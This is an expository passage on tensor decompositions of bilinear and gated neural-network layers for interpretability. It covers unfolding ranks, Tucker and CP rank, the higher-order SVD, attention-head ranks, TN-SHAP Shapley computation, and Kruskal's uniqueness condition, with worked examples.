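An unfolding rearranges a tensor's entries into a matrix. Some of the modes index the rows and the rest index the columns, with one row or column for each combination of their indices. A tensor of order three has three unfoldings with a single mode in the rows, and their transposes have the same ranks. For a bilinear layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, each of the three has 512 rows and 512² = 262,144 columns.

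For the running example, f(x) = (2·x₁·x₂, x₁²), the unfoldings have two rows and four columns. The columns run through the other two indices in the order (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2):

| Mode in the rows | Symmetrised tensor S | Rank | Raw tensor T | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | (0, 2, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| First input | (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | (0, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
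| Second input | (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |

The three unfoldings of S are the same matrix here, although in general only the two input unfoldings of a symmetrised tensor must be equal. The rows of this matrix are perpendicular and have lengths √2 and 1, so those lengths are its singular values.

The output rank of the symmetrised tensor is the dimension of the subspace spanned by the layer's outputs. The input rank is the number of independent input directions that affect those outputs. If a layer with 512 inputs has input rank 20, the input can change along 492 independent directions without affecting any output. This holds for every possible input, including inputs that appear in no dataset.

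We can't draw the same conclusion from the raw tensor. Its first-input rank is 1 because both rows of L in the example are (1, 0), so that side of the multiplication uses only x₁, but x₂ still affects the output through R. Swapping the first hidden unit's rows of L and R changes the ranks from 2, 1 and 2 to 2, 2 and 1 without changing the function. In a larger layer, L might use one ten-dimensional subspace of the input and R another. The raw tensor would then have rank 10 in each input mode, while the layer could respond to 20 dimensions.

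### The Tucker decomposition

The list of ranks with one mode at a time in the rows is the tensor's Tucker rank, also known as its multilinear rank. It is (2, 2, 2) for S and (2, 1, 2) for T. The name comes from the Tucker decomposition, which writes a tensor as a smaller tensor G, the core, multiplied by a factor matrix in each mode:

Tᵢⱼₖ = Σ Gₐᵦ꜀ Uᵢₐ Vⱼᵦ Wₖ꜀  (summing over a, b and c, written here as ₐ, ᵦ and ꜀)

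The columns of U, V and W are directions in the output space and the two input spaces. Each entry of the core sets how strongly one direction from V and one from W jointly affect one direction from U.

A core with sides of length R₁, R₂ and R₃ can only produce a tensor whose unfoldings have ranks of at most R₁, R₂ and R₃, respectively. *Tensor Cookbook* (Rakhshan and Rabusseau, 2026) shows that the converse also holds. All three sides can therefore shrink to the unfolding ranks at the same time, without a smaller rank in one mode requiring a larger one in another.

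For a bilinear layer whose symmetrised tensor has Tucker rank (p, q, q), both input modes can use the same factor matrix V. The decomposed layer compresses the input to q numbers, computes p quadratic functions of them, and expands the results to the full output space. With 512 inputs and outputs and p = q = 50, the factor matrices and the core hold about 176,000 numbers, compared with 134 million in the full tensor.

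### Computing it with the higher-order SVD

In *A Multilinear Singular Value Decomposition* (De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, 2000), the higher-order SVD appears as a generalisation of the matrix SVD. It consists of ordinary SVDs followed by a projection:

1. For each mode, form the unfolding with that mode in the rows and compute its SVD.
2. Keep the left singular vectors (the u's in the SVD formula) with the largest singular values. They become the columns of that mode's factor matrix.
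3. Project the tensor onto the chosen directions in every mode to get the core.

Keeping every nonzero singular value reproduces the tensor exactly. The computation takes polynomial time, so the number of operations grows as a fixed power of the tensor's size. For n inputs and n outputs, each SVD takes on the order of n⁴ operations, or about 70 billion when n is 512, which is modest for a modern processor.

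A bilinear layer allows a shortcut that avoids building the tensor. The squared singular values of the output unfolding are the eigenvalues of DKDᵀ, where K has a row and a column for each hidden unit:

K(h, m) = ½[(Lₕ·Lₘ)(Rₕ·Rₘ) + (Lₕ·Rₘ)(Rₕ·Lₘ)]

This requires only dot products between rows of L and R. In the running example, K is diagonal with entries ½ and 1, and D is diagonal with entries 2 and 1. The product DKDᵀ is therefore diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and their square roots are again the singular values √2 and 1.

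To approximate the tensor, one keeps fewer directions. The error is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two tensors. The squared error is at most the sum of the squared singular values dropped across the three modes. Any approximation with the same Tucker rank has a squared error at least as large as the sum of the squared singular values dropped in any single mode. The error of the higher-order SVD is therefore at most √3, or about 1.73, times the smallest possible error for that Tucker rank. Truncating the SVD of a matrix gives the best approximation, but finding the best approximation of a tensor with a given Tucker rank is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

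The truncation chooses each mode's directions separately, which can go wrong, as the running example shows. If we keep one direction per mode, the method keeps e₁ three times, because e₁ has the largest singular value in every mode. The only core entry left is S₁₁₁, the effect of x₁² on output 1, which is zero. The approximation is therefore the zero tensor, with an error of √3 ≈ 1.73, while the best approximation with Tucker rank (1, 1, 1) has an error of about 1.29.

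Vannieuwenhoven, Vandebril and Meerbergen (2012), in *A New Truncation Strategy for the Higher-Order Singular Value Decomposition*, propose truncating one mode at a time and computing each SVD on the already truncated tensor. This takes fewer operations because the tensor shrinks after each step. In the example, it also reduces the error to √2 ≈ 1.41. After the first step keeps e₁ as the output direction, only the product of x₁ and x₂ remains, and the later steps fit the input directions to it.

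### Small subspaces, many interactions

A low Tucker rank means that a layer reads from a small subspace and writes to a small subspace. If a layer reads only 50 of 512 dimensions, for example, a researcher can ignore the rest. But the Tucker rank doesn't measure how complicated the computation inside those subspaces is, because every entry of the core may be nonzero. With p = q = 50, there are 1,275 distinct pairs of input directions (counting each direction paired with itself) and 50 output directions, so up to 63,750 interactions remain.

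The Tucker rank does put limits on the CP rank, the number of rank-one terms that the tensor needs. Each rank-one term becomes a rank-one matrix in any unfolding, so the CP rank is at least as large as every unfolding rank. For an upper limit, take any two modes of the core. Each pair of directions from those modes needs only one rank-one term, with a suitable vector in the third mode. For a Tucker rank of (p, q, q), this gives

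max(p, q) ≤ CP rank ≤ min(pq, q²)

When p and q are both 50, the CP rank is between 50 and 2,500, and for the running example it is between 2 and 4. The eigendecompositions of the separate outputs already gave an upper limit of 3, so the CP rank of the running example is either 2 or 3.

Layers that a person would describe differently can also have the same Tucker rank. The layer g(x) = (x₁², x₂²) has Tucker rank (2, 2, 2), the same as the running example, but each of its outputs depends on a single input. A layer that squares each of 512 inputs separately has the highest possible Tucker rank, (512, 512, 512), although one short sentence describes it completely. A layer in a language model may have to handle features in every part of its input space, so a high Tucker rank there would be weak evidence against a simple mechanism.

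The entries of the core don't settle the matter either, because they depend on the directions chosen within each subspace. Tarasov and colleagues point out that any invertible change to a factor matrix is possible as long as the core changes to compensate. They conclude that the factors and the core are "not directly interpretable". In the layer g, a core along the original axes has two nonzero entries out of eight. If we rotate the input axes by 45 degrees, so that x₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and x₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, the outputs become

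x₁² = ½z₁² + z₁z₂ + ½z₂²  and  x₂² = ½z₁² − z₁z₂ + ½z₂²

Now all eight entries are nonzero. The higher-order SVD usually removes this freedom to rotate the axes by ordering directions by their singular values. But in g, both singular values are 1 in every mode, so the ordering can't distinguish the original axes from the rotated ones.

### Output directions in a digit classifier

Pearce and colleagues tried this kind of decomposition on their MNIST network to find output directions without choosing them in advance. They used only the output unfolding, whose rows are the digits' interaction matrices, each written as a long list. Its SVD pairs each output direction with an interaction matrix and orders the pairs by singular value. They then split each of these matrices into eigenvectors, as they had done for single digits. In the terminology of Tarasov and colleagues, the SVD step is a Tucker-1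 decomposition, because it compresses one mode and leaves the other two unchanged.

The output direction with the largest singular value contrasts the 1, 4 and 7, which have a strong vertical stroke, with digits that have a strong horizontal one, mainly the 5. The second makes a similar distinction based on the orientation of the stroke in the top half of the image. These are recognisable concepts that several digits share, which a separate eigendecomposition for each digit can't show. Later directions often pick out parts of digits that seem meaningful but are harder to describe, and a single digit, such as 5 or 6, dominates some of these directions.

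Pearce and colleagues judge the results "not particularly more interpretable" than those from decomposing by digit. They expect the method to become more useful, and to need more computation, as the number of classes grows. MNIST is an unfavourable test because its only outputs are ten digit scores, so the unfolding has at most ten singular values and there is little to compress. The digits also have obvious meanings, which their mixtures lack. The experiment doesn't cover the hidden layers of a language model, which have hundreds of output coordinates without obvious meanings.

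The SVD also requires perpendicular output directions, and it doesn't determine them uniquely when singular values are equal. In the layer g, any rotation of the two outputs is equally valid. The corresponding interaction matrices are mixtures of the one for x₁² and the one for x₂². Up to scale, only those two original matrices have rank one, and all the other mixtures have rank two. A search for rank-one matrices among the mixtures would therefore recover the two squares.

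In *Tensor Decompositions via Two-Mode Higher-Order SVD (HOSVD)*, Wang and Song (2016) unfold a symmetric tensor along two modes at once instead of one, and use rank-one constraints to identify its components. Their method is for tensors whose components are nearly perpendicular. Features in superposition overlap, so the method may not carry over to language models.

### One attention head, several ranks

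For a three-mode tensor, the Tucker rank covers every unfolding, because any division of the modes into rows and columns leaves one mode by itself. A four-mode tensor can also be unfolded in three ways by dividing its modes into two pairs. The Tucker rank doesn't include the ranks of these unfoldings, which can be very different.

An attention head, the part of a transformer that copies information between positions in a text, is an example. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head with two matrices. W_QK gives each pair of positions a score that determines how much the current position reads from the other. W_OV determines what the head writes when it reads from a position. Each is the product of two narrower matrices whose shared dimension is the head dimension.

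Let x be the activation vector at the current position and y the vector at a position that it reads from. Without softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, the contribution of y to the head's output is

(xᵀ W_QK y) · W_OV y

The score on the left multiplies every coordinate of the vector on the right. Multiplying out gives a weight tensor of order four, the outer product W_QK ⊗ W_OV. Its modes are the query (the coordinates of x), the key (the coordinates of y in the score), the value (the coordinates of y in the copied information) and the output. Each entry is an entry of W_QK times an entry of W_OV.

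Suppose the head dimension is 64 and both matrices have rank 64, the highest rank that this allows. The ranks of the unfoldings are then as follows:

| Modes in the rows | Modes in the columns | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | Value and output | 1 |
| Any single mode | The other three | 64 |
| Query and output | Key and value | 4,096 |
| Query and value | Key and output | 4,096 |

In the first row of the table, each matrix becomes one long list, and the tensor is the outer product of the two lists. This expresses algebraically that a head's two matrices work independently. For a single mode, such as the query, the rank is the rank of W_QK. Both matrices have rank 64, so the Tucker rank is (64, 64, 64, 64).

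The other two pairings split up both matrices and give a Kronecker product, a matrix that contains every product of an entry of one matrix with an entry of the other. Rakhshan and Rabusseau describe the Kronecker product as one of the unfoldings of an outer product. Its rank is the product of the two matrices' ranks, here 64 × 64 = 4,096. For example, if both matrices are the two-by-two identity, the first pairing gives a matrix of rank 1, and the other two give matrices of rank 4.

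Pairing query and output against key and value separates the current position from the positions it reads. Without softmax, the head can add up all the information it uses from the other positions before applying the query. The sum is a 64 × 64 table of key and value coordinates, so it holds 4,096 numbers. The rank is how many numbers have to pass from the other positions to the current one.

The CP rank is also 4,096. It can't be lower, because one of the unfoldings already has that rank, or higher, because W_QK and W_OV are each a sum of 64 outer products, so their product expands into 64 × 64 rank-one terms. This head therefore has a rank of 1, 64 or 4,096, depending on the measure. The rank of 1 is closest to how people explain attention heads, but finding it requires knowing which modes belong together. Here, we know that from the architecture. For an unfamiliar tensor, someone would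 have to search the groupings, and their number roughly doubles with each extra mode, reaching 255 for the nine modes of three stacked bilinear layers.

The rank of 1 also depends on keeping the key and value modes separate. In the formula without softmax, both modes receive the same vector y, so the output depends only on the average of W_QK ⊗ W_OV and a copy with those two modes swapped. In the first pairing, the original has rank 1 and the swapped copy has rank 4,096, so their average has rank at least 4,095. The rank of 1 is therefore a property of one way of writing the function, as is the Tucker rank of (2, 1, 2) in the running example.

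Real heads use softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of these exponentials, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The output is then no longer a polynomial in the inputs, and W_QK ⊗ W_OV isn't an exact weight tensor for the head. The scores before softmax still depend on x and y only through W_QK, and once the attention weights are fixed, the output is still a weighted sum of the vectors W_OV y. Softmax also gives the two matrices separate roles, since only the scores pass through it, which makes it more reasonable to treat the key and value modes as distinct.

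The ranks of 64 for the separate matrices therefore still apply to a standard head, but the figure of 4,096 applies only to the version without softmax. The bilinear attention of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues does have an exact tensor, which has six modes because the method multiplies two sets of scores. With a head dimension of 64, the raw version would have a CP rank of up to 64³ = 262,144.

### Low rank that makes a calculation cheap

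Unfolding ranks are also useful when no one needs to interpret the tensor itself. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) uses them to speed up the calculation of Shapley values, a common way of explaining a model's predictions. A feature's Shapley value is its share of a prediction, calculated as an average, over groups of the other features, of how much the prediction changes when the feature joins the group. With n features there are 2ⁿ groups, so direct calculation quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

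Their method, TN-SHAP, first fits a simpler function, or surrogate, to the model's behaviour around a given input. The surrogate is a weighted sum of products of features, in which no product repeats a feature. Each group of features has one weight, so for n features the weights form a tensor with n modes of size two. TN-SHAP stores this tensor as a tensor network, a set of small tensors joined by shared indices. Cutting the network in two gives an unfolding, a matrix with rows indexed by the features on one side of the cut and columns indexed by the rest. Rakhshan and Rabusseau prove that the unfolding's rank is at most the product of the sizes of the indices that the cut crosses. If these sizes are small, evaluating the surrogate takes little compute.

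To get the Shapley value of one feature, TN-SHAP multiplies all the other features by a number t and evaluates the surrogate with the feature present and with it absent. The difference is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1, so n values of t are enough to determine it. This takes 2n evaluations instead of 2ⁿ. The Shapley value is the average of the polynomial between t = 0 and t = 1, found by dividing each coefficient of tˢ by s + 1 and adding the results. The paper prints different weights for this step, which are wrong for this polynomial. For the function x₁ of two features, they give the first feature a Shapley value of ½x₁ instead of x₁. Correcting the weights doesn't change the number of evaluations.

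The calculation is exact for the surrogate but not for the original model. If the surrogate's value for every group is within ε of the model's, each Shapley value is off by at most 2ε. For interactions among k features, the bound grows to 2ᵏε.

On artificial functions with 50 features, TN-SHAP took about 20 milliseconds per input, compared with 447 for KernelSHAP-IQ, a sampling method. In the abstract of the published version, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) report a speed-up of 25 to 1,000 times at comparable accuracy. These figures leave out the time spent fitting the surrogate. On a diabetes dataset, TN-SHAP took 2.8 milliseconds for single-feature values, or 68.2 with its share of the fitting time included, compared with 87.5 for the fastest sampling run.

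Accuracy on that dataset fell sharply as more features were considered together. The cosine similarity with the exact values was 0.994 for single features, 0.64 for pairs and 0.14 for triples. Sampling with 1,000 queries did about as badly on pairs and triples. So the explanations were reliable for single features but poor for the interactions that a weight tensor is supposed to reveal.

It is also unclear how much low rank contributed to the results on real data, where the surrogates had a rank of 16 and covered eight to ten features. With two entries per mode, dividing eight features into two groups of four gives a 16-by-16 matrix, so a rank of 16 is no restriction. For ten features, the highest possible rank is 32.

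In a separate experiment, Heidari and colleagues tested lower ranks directly by fitting small tensor networks to a larger one of rank 14 or 16 (the paper gives both figures). At rank 3, the fitted network explained 96% of the variance in the values for single features but only 74% for triples. At rank 5, it explained at least 99% for both.

Low rank lets the calculation take little compute even when the function has many interactions. The product (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + xₙ) has rank 1 across every cut, but it expands into 2ⁿ terms, one for each subset of the features. A person can still understand this function from its factored form. A fitted network of rank 16 is much harder to read, because each of its internal tensors can hold 4,096 numbers, and none of them has to correspond to anything a person would recognise. TN-SHAP uses these numbers only to calculate the Shapley values, which are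 what people read.

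## CP rank: counting the products a layer computes

CP rank is an attempt to count what a layer does inside the subspaces that the Tucker rank measures. A CP decomposition writes a third-order tensor as a sum of rank-one terms,

T = a₁⊗b₁⊗c₁ + a₂⊗b₂⊗c₂ + …

and the CP rank is the smallest number of terms that gives T exactly. For a matrix, the same definition gives the ordinary rank. CP stands for "canonical polyadic". Older papers also use the names Candecomp and Parafac because, as Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2014), in *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors*, recount, several people discovered the decomposition independently.

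### A ceiling set by the architecture

A bilinear layer's weights give a CP decomposition of its raw tensor, with one term per hidden unit. The tensor's CP rank is therefore at most the number of hidden units, and is lower only if fewer units could produce the same tensor.

For the TinyStories layers with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, the CP rank is at most 2,048. To judge whether that is low, we can compare it with the rank of an arbitrary tensor of the same shape. A rank-one term consists of three vectors with 512 entries each, or 1,536 numbers. Two of these are redundant, because doubling one vector and halving another leaves the term unchanged, so each term has 1,534 free numbers. The tensor has 512³ entries (about 134 million), so matching an arbitrary one takes at least 512³/1,534 terms, which rounds up to 87,496.

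This count shows only that fewer terms are not enough. Chiantini and Ottaviani (2011), in *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank*, credit Strassen and Lickteig with proving that almost all n×n×n tensors of complex numbers have exactly the rank the count predicts, except when n is 3. The rank shared by almost all complex tensors of a given size is called the generic rank. For tensors of real numbers, several ranks can each occur with positive probability. According to Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, the smallest of these equals the generic rank, and the highest possible rank of any tensor of that size is at most twice the generic rank.

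Every layer of this shape, trained or not, has a CP rank of at most 2.3% of the generic rank. With random weights, the CP rank of the raw tensor is exactly 2,048 with probability one. Training doesn't change this rank unless some weights line up exactly or a hidden unit drops to zero.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the layer's function depends only on the symmetrised tensor, which has about 67 million independent entries. The same kind of count shows that an arbitrary quadratic function from 512 inputs to 512 outputs needs at least 43,834 hidden units, which is still 21 times as many as the layer has.

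A low CP rank is a finding about training only if it is clearly below the number of hidden units. Suppose a layer with 2,048 hidden units had a Tucker rank of (50, 50, 50). The generic rank of a 50×50×50 tensor is 845, so the CP rank could be at most twice that, 1,690, and at least 358 of the hidden units would be unnecessary. For approximations, a fair comparison would be with an untrained layer of the same shape. If 200 terms reproduce a trained layer well and an untrained one badly, training has made the layer simpler.

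Sometimes researchers impose a low CP rank. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder but takes input from several layers of a network at once, so its encoder weights form a tensor with modes for activation coordinates, features and layers. *fmxcoders* (2026) describes a version that stores this tensor as a CP decomposition. Each term combines a direction in activation space with weights over features and weights over layers, and all features share the same terms. For d coordinates, s features, ℓ layers and m terms, the encoder needs m(d + s + ℓ) numbers instead of dsℓ. The designer chooses m in advance, so the encoder's low rank isn't evidence about the network it was trained on.

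### The raw and symmetrised tensors can have different CP ranks

In the running example, f(x) = (2·x₁·x₂, x₁²), the raw tensor is a sum of two terms, one for each hidden unit. Its output unfolding has rank 2, so one term is not enough, and its CP rank is 2. The unfoldings and interaction matrices showed only that the symmetrised tensor S has CP rank 2 or 3. A short argument rules out 2, so the CP rank of S is 3.

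Suppose that S were a₁⊗b₁⊗c₁ + a₂⊗b₂⊗c₂. Let B be the matrix with columns b₁ and b₂, and C the matrix with columns c₁ and c₂. Fixing an output only changes how much each term counts, so the interaction matrices of the two outputs would be

S₁ = B E₁ Cᵀ  and  S₂ = B E₂ Cᵀ

where E₁ and E₂ are diagonal. Borsoi and colleagues describe a CP decomposition in this way, as a joint factorisation of all the slices of a tensor. In the example, S₁ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). It is invertible, so B, E₁ and C must be invertible too, and we can form

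N = S₂S₁⁻¹ = B (E₂E₁⁻¹) B⁻¹

Calculating N directly gives the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), so N² = 0. But N² also equals B (E₂E₁⁻¹)² B⁻¹, so the square of the diagonal matrix E₂E₁⁻¹ would have to be zero. A diagonal matrix whose square is zero is itself zero, which would make N zero. Since N is not zero, two terms can't be enough.

The layer computes its function with two hidden units, but the tensor that exactly represents the function has CP rank 3. The rank is higher because symmetrising splits a product of two different directions into two rank-one terms, and only some of the resulting terms in this example can be merged.

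A different problem with the CP rank of the raw tensor is that it can count things that have no effect on the layer's output. Suppose two hidden units both compute x₁x₂ for output 1, one with e₁ in L and e₂ in R, and the other with the reverse. The raw tensor has CP rank 2, but swapping the second unit's rows between L and R reduces the rank to 1 without changing the function. If the second unit keeps its original rows but has an output weight of −1, the two units cancel and the layer always outputs zero, yet the raw tensor still has CP rank 2.

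A third number avoids both problems: the smallest number of hidden units that could compute the function. It equals the lowest CP rank among all raw tensors with the same symmetrised tensor. A fourth is the smallest number of hidden units if each may only square a single direction, so that its rows of L and R are equal. The four numbers are related as follows:

product units needed ≤ CP rank of S ≤ squared units needed ≤ 2 × product units needed

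The first inequality holds because each term in a CP decomposition of S can be turned into a hidden unit. The second holds because each squared unit is a rank-one term of S. The third holds because a product can be written as a difference of two squares. In the running example, the numbers from left to right are 2, 3, 3 and 4. The three squares can be (x₁ + x₂)², (x₁ − x₂)² and x₁². For a layer with 2,048 hidden units, the CP rank of the symmetrised tensor can be as high as 4,096.

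### Exact counts for a single output

For a single output, the eigenvalues of the interaction matrix give the number of squares and products, as we saw earlier. Arefin and colleagues call a unit "tied" if it uses the same direction twice and "untied" if the two directions may differ. They prove that no smaller number works, so an output with n₊ positive and n₋ negative eigenvalues needs exactly

n₊ + n₋ squared units,  or  max(n₊, n₋) product units

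The first number is the rank of the matrix.

To see that max(n₊, n₋) product units are enough, pair each positive eigenvalue λ with a negative one, −μ. If their eigenvectors are q and p, define u = √λ·q + √μ·p and v = √λ·q − √μ·p. Then

(u·x)(v·x) = λ(q·x)² − μ(p·x)²

and one unit covers both. Any eigenvalues left over have the same sign, and each needs a unit of its own.

Fewer units can't compute the same output. Each product unit is a difference of two squares, so m units give a sum with at most m positive squares and m negative ones. Suppose n₊ > m. The eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues span a space of dimension n₊, and the output is positive for every nonzero x in that space. Setting the positive squares to zero imposes at most m linear conditions on x, so some nonzero x in the space meets them all. For that x, only negative squares remain, so the output can't be positive, which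 is a contradiction. The same argument with the signs swapped shows that n₋ can't exceed m either.

Using product units instead of squared units therefore reduces the number of units by min(n₊, n₋), which is zero when all the eigenvalues have the same sign. For example, x₁² + x₂² takes two units of either kind, while x₁² − x₂² takes two squared units but only one product unit.

Arefin and colleagues tested the formula by fitting layers of different widths to quadratic functions of eight inputs. The functions covered six combinations of n₊ and n₋, and all their nonzero eigenvalues were 1 or −1. In each case, the fit was exact to within rounding error at the predicted width, but a substantial error remained with one unit fewer.

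The formula gives the number of units needed for an exact match, but the error can shrink well before that point. In another test, the target had two eigenvalues of 1 and two of −1. With one, two and three squared units, the error was 75%, 50% and 25% of the sum of the target's squared entries, and with four it was zero. In trained layers, noise makes almost every eigenvalue nonzero. An output with 512 nonzero eigenvalues needs at least 256 product units for an exact match, even if only a few dozen eigenvalues matter.

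No comparable formula covers several outputs at once. Adding the counts for the separate outputs gives an upper limit, but the true number is lower when outputs can share units.

### Products of more than two inputs

The gap in how many units of each kind are needed can grow with the degree. For degree k, Arefin and colleagues compare pure powers, (u·x)ᵏ, with units of the form (u·x)ᵏ⁻¹(v·x), which use one direction k − 1 times and another once. The polynomial x₁ᵏ⁻¹x₂ needs one unit of the second form but k pure powers.

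For k = 3, one way to write it with three cubes is

6·x₁²·x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)³ − (x₁ − x₂)³ − 2·x₂³

Two cubes are not enough. The symmetric tensor of 3·x₁²·x₂ has the same entries as S in the running example, although its three modes are all inputs and it has no output mode. Two cubes would therefore give S a CP rank of 2, which we have already ruled out. For general k, the result follows from a known formula. The number of powers that a product of variables needs is found by adding one to each exponent, leaving out the smallest result and multiplying the rest. For x₁ᵏ⁻¹x₂, this gives k.

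The advantage depends on the form of the target. The product x₁x₂x₃ requires four units of the form (u·x)³, two of the form (u·x)²(v·x), or one that multiplies projections onto three different directions. The count therefore depends on the type of unit. A person would probably call x₁x₂x₃ a single product, which matches the count only for the last type.

In numerical fits for k from 2 to 5, a single product-type unit matched x₁ᵏ⁻¹x₂ up to rounding error every time, while a single pure power left a large error. With at least two but fewer than k powers, the error was usually 10⁻⁷ or less but not zero, because sums of two powers can come arbitrarily close to this polynomial without equaling it (its border rank is two). A polynomial needs at most k times as many pure powers as product-type units, and a typical one has a smaller ratio. In fits to 14 random polynomials of degree 3 to 6, the ratio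 was between one and two.

### How much carries over to SwiGLU

The counts for each degree apply separately to the terms of a SwiGLU layer's power series. Near zero, the gate function is

g(z) = ½z + ¼z² − z⁴/48 + …

so a hidden unit g(u·x)(v·x) equals

½(u·x)(v·x) + ¼(u·x)²(v·x) − (u·x)⁴(v·x)/48 + …

At every degree, each hidden unit contributes one term of the form Arefin and colleagues analyse. If the degree-3 part of a function needs ten such terms, a SwiGLU layer that computes the function exactly needs at least ten hidden units. Ten may not be enough, because a unit's terms at different degrees all use the same two directions, and the gate fixes their relative sizes.

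Arefin and colleagues give an example where the bound is lower than the number of hidden units required. The function (g(x₁) + g(2x₁))·x₂ needs only one term at every degree, since its degree-k part is a multiple of x₁ᵏ⁻¹x₂. But for a single SwiGLU unit, the coefficients at degrees 2 and 3 determine the coefficient at degree 5, and this function has a different coefficient there, so it takes two hidden units.

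Their experiments give only partial support for an advantage of untied gated layers in practice. On x₁²x₂, four untied SwiGLU units had about a tenth of the error of eight tied ones, which have the same number of input weights. On x₁x₂, two untied units and four tied units both fitted almost perfectly. They also trained small tied and untied layers to imitate three other small networks: a tied SwiGLU layer, an untied one and an ordinary network. With about the same number of parameters, the tied layers had lower errors on average than the untied ones when imitating the tied SwiGLU layer or the ordinary network. The exact counts hold for polynomials, but they are weak evidence about what makes SwiGLU work in language models, because all of these targets were synthetic.

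### Why the terms themselves are attractive

Researchers who use CP decompositions often care more about the terms than about their number. For a tensor with three or more modes, the terms are often unique, apart from their order and the scaling of the vectors within each term. The terms of a matrix factorization are mostly a matter of choice, because if M = ABᵀ, then replacing A by AQ and B by B(Q⁻¹)ᵀ gives the same M for any invertible matrix Q. The SVD restricts this choice by requiring perpendicular directions, but the network's features need not be perpendicular. Tucker decompositions have the same freedom as matrix factorizations.

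Suppose a layer has two outputs,

(a·x)² + (b·x)²  and  (a·x)² − (b·x)²

where a and b are 60 degrees apart. Output 1 is the earlier example whose eigenvectors are neither a nor b. But the whole tensor has only one CP decomposition with two terms, and its input directions are a and b. The second output provides the information that a single matrix lacks. Since features in superposition overlap, this is just what an interpreter would want.

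Uniqueness also made CP decomposition popular in chemistry. Chiantini and colleagues describe its use for mixtures of fluorescent chemicals, where the modes of the tensor are the sample, the wavelength of the incoming light and the wavelength of the outgoing light. Each chemical contributes one rank-one term, so a unique decomposition recovers the separate chemicals. In this case there is a physical reason to expect the data to be a sum of such terms. We have no similar guarantee that a mechanism in a neural network is a single rank-one term, and even a unique decomposition may have terms we can't interpret.

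### Kruskal's condition

The best-known test for uniqueness is a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. It uses a stricter version of matrix rank called k-rank, which is the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. If any two columns are multiples of each other, the k-rank is at most 1.

In a decomposition with m terms, the vectors for each of the three modes form the columns of a matrix. The decomposition is unique if the k-ranks of these three matrices add up to at least 2m + 2. In the example with a and b, m is 2 and each k-rank is 2, so the sum is 6, which equals 2m + 2.

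The raw tensor of the running example fails the test. Both hidden units have e₁ as their row of L, so that k-rank is 1 and the sum is 5. The decomposition isn't unique, either. The function is x₁ times (2x₂, x₁), and two other hidden units could compute

p = x₁(2x₂ + x₁)  and  q = x₁(2x₂ − x₁)

Output 1 is then ½(p + q) and output 2 is ½(p − q). The products p and q give the same raw tensor, entry by entry, as the original pair, so someone who started from the tensor would have no mathematical reason to prefer the original pair.

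A k-rank can't exceed the number of rows in its matrix, so at width 512 the three k-ranks add up to at most 1,536. The condition can therefore cover at most (1,536 − 2)/2 = 767 terms. *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013) notes that the limit is the same when the interaction matrices are symmetric, as they are for a layer of squared units. The TinyStories layer has 2,048 hidden units, so its k-ranks would need to add up to 4,098, which is well above the maximum.

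If no columns are unexpectedly dependent, the digit classifier with 512 hidden units just meets Kruskal's condition. Its output mode has a k-rank of 10 and its two input modes have k-ranks of 512 each, for a total of 1,034. The condition requires at least 1,026.

### Beyond 767 terms

Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Tarasov and colleagues point out, and typical tensors have unique decompositions well beyond the cases it covers. A decomposition with m terms is generically unique if it is unique for all choices of the vectors except a set of measure zero. This means that the probability of drawing random vectors that give a non-unique decomposition is zero, as *Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation* (2025) explains. The proofs usually concern complex numbers, but the same paper notes that the results also hold for real tensors of the same size.

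The known range has grown to nearly the largest possible. For tensors with 512 entries along each mode, the results give:

| Result | Terms covered |
|---|---|
| Kruskal's condition | 767 |
| Chiantini and Ottaviani | 65,536 |
| Strassen's bound, as extended by later work | 86,983 |
| Range given by Borsoi and colleagues | 87,494 |

Generic uniqueness is impossible above the generic rank of 87,496, and the last figure is only slightly lower. A theorem in *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2022) explains why the two are so close. Roughly, if counting free parameters correctly predicts the dimension of the set of sums with m + 1 terms, and those sums don't fill the whole space, then a generic sum of m terms has only one decomposition. Small tensors can still be exceptions. Chiantini and Ottaviani show that a typical 4×4×4 tensor of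 rank 6 has exactly two decompositions, although the generic rank for that shape is 7.

The TinyStories layer has 2,048 hidden units, which is well inside this range, but that doesn't guarantee its decomposition is unique. First, a generic result implies only that exceptions are rare, so it can't certify a particular decomposition as Kruskal's condition can. Chiantini and colleagues developed a computer test for particular decompositions and used it to prove uniqueness for a 5×5×5 tensor of rank 7, whereas Kruskal's condition applies only up to rank 6 for tensors of that size. Second, their systematic checks of generic uniqueness covered tensors with up to 15,000 entries, and this layer's tensor has 134 million.

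The other reason is that trained weights aren't random. If a layer has learned to combine one feature with many others, several hidden units may read the same direction, as in the running example. The directions are unlikely to match exactly, and a tiny change is normally enough to make a non-unique decomposition unique, but that change then determines the terms. Slightly perturbing the original hidden units of the running example gives almost the same tensor as slightly perturbing p and q, yet the two tensors have unique decompositions into very different products.

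An interpreter needs similar tensors to have similar terms. *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (2013) proves a version of Kruskal's theorem with this stability, but the theorem requires the columns to be independent by a safe margin. Like the original, it allows far fewer terms than the generic results do.

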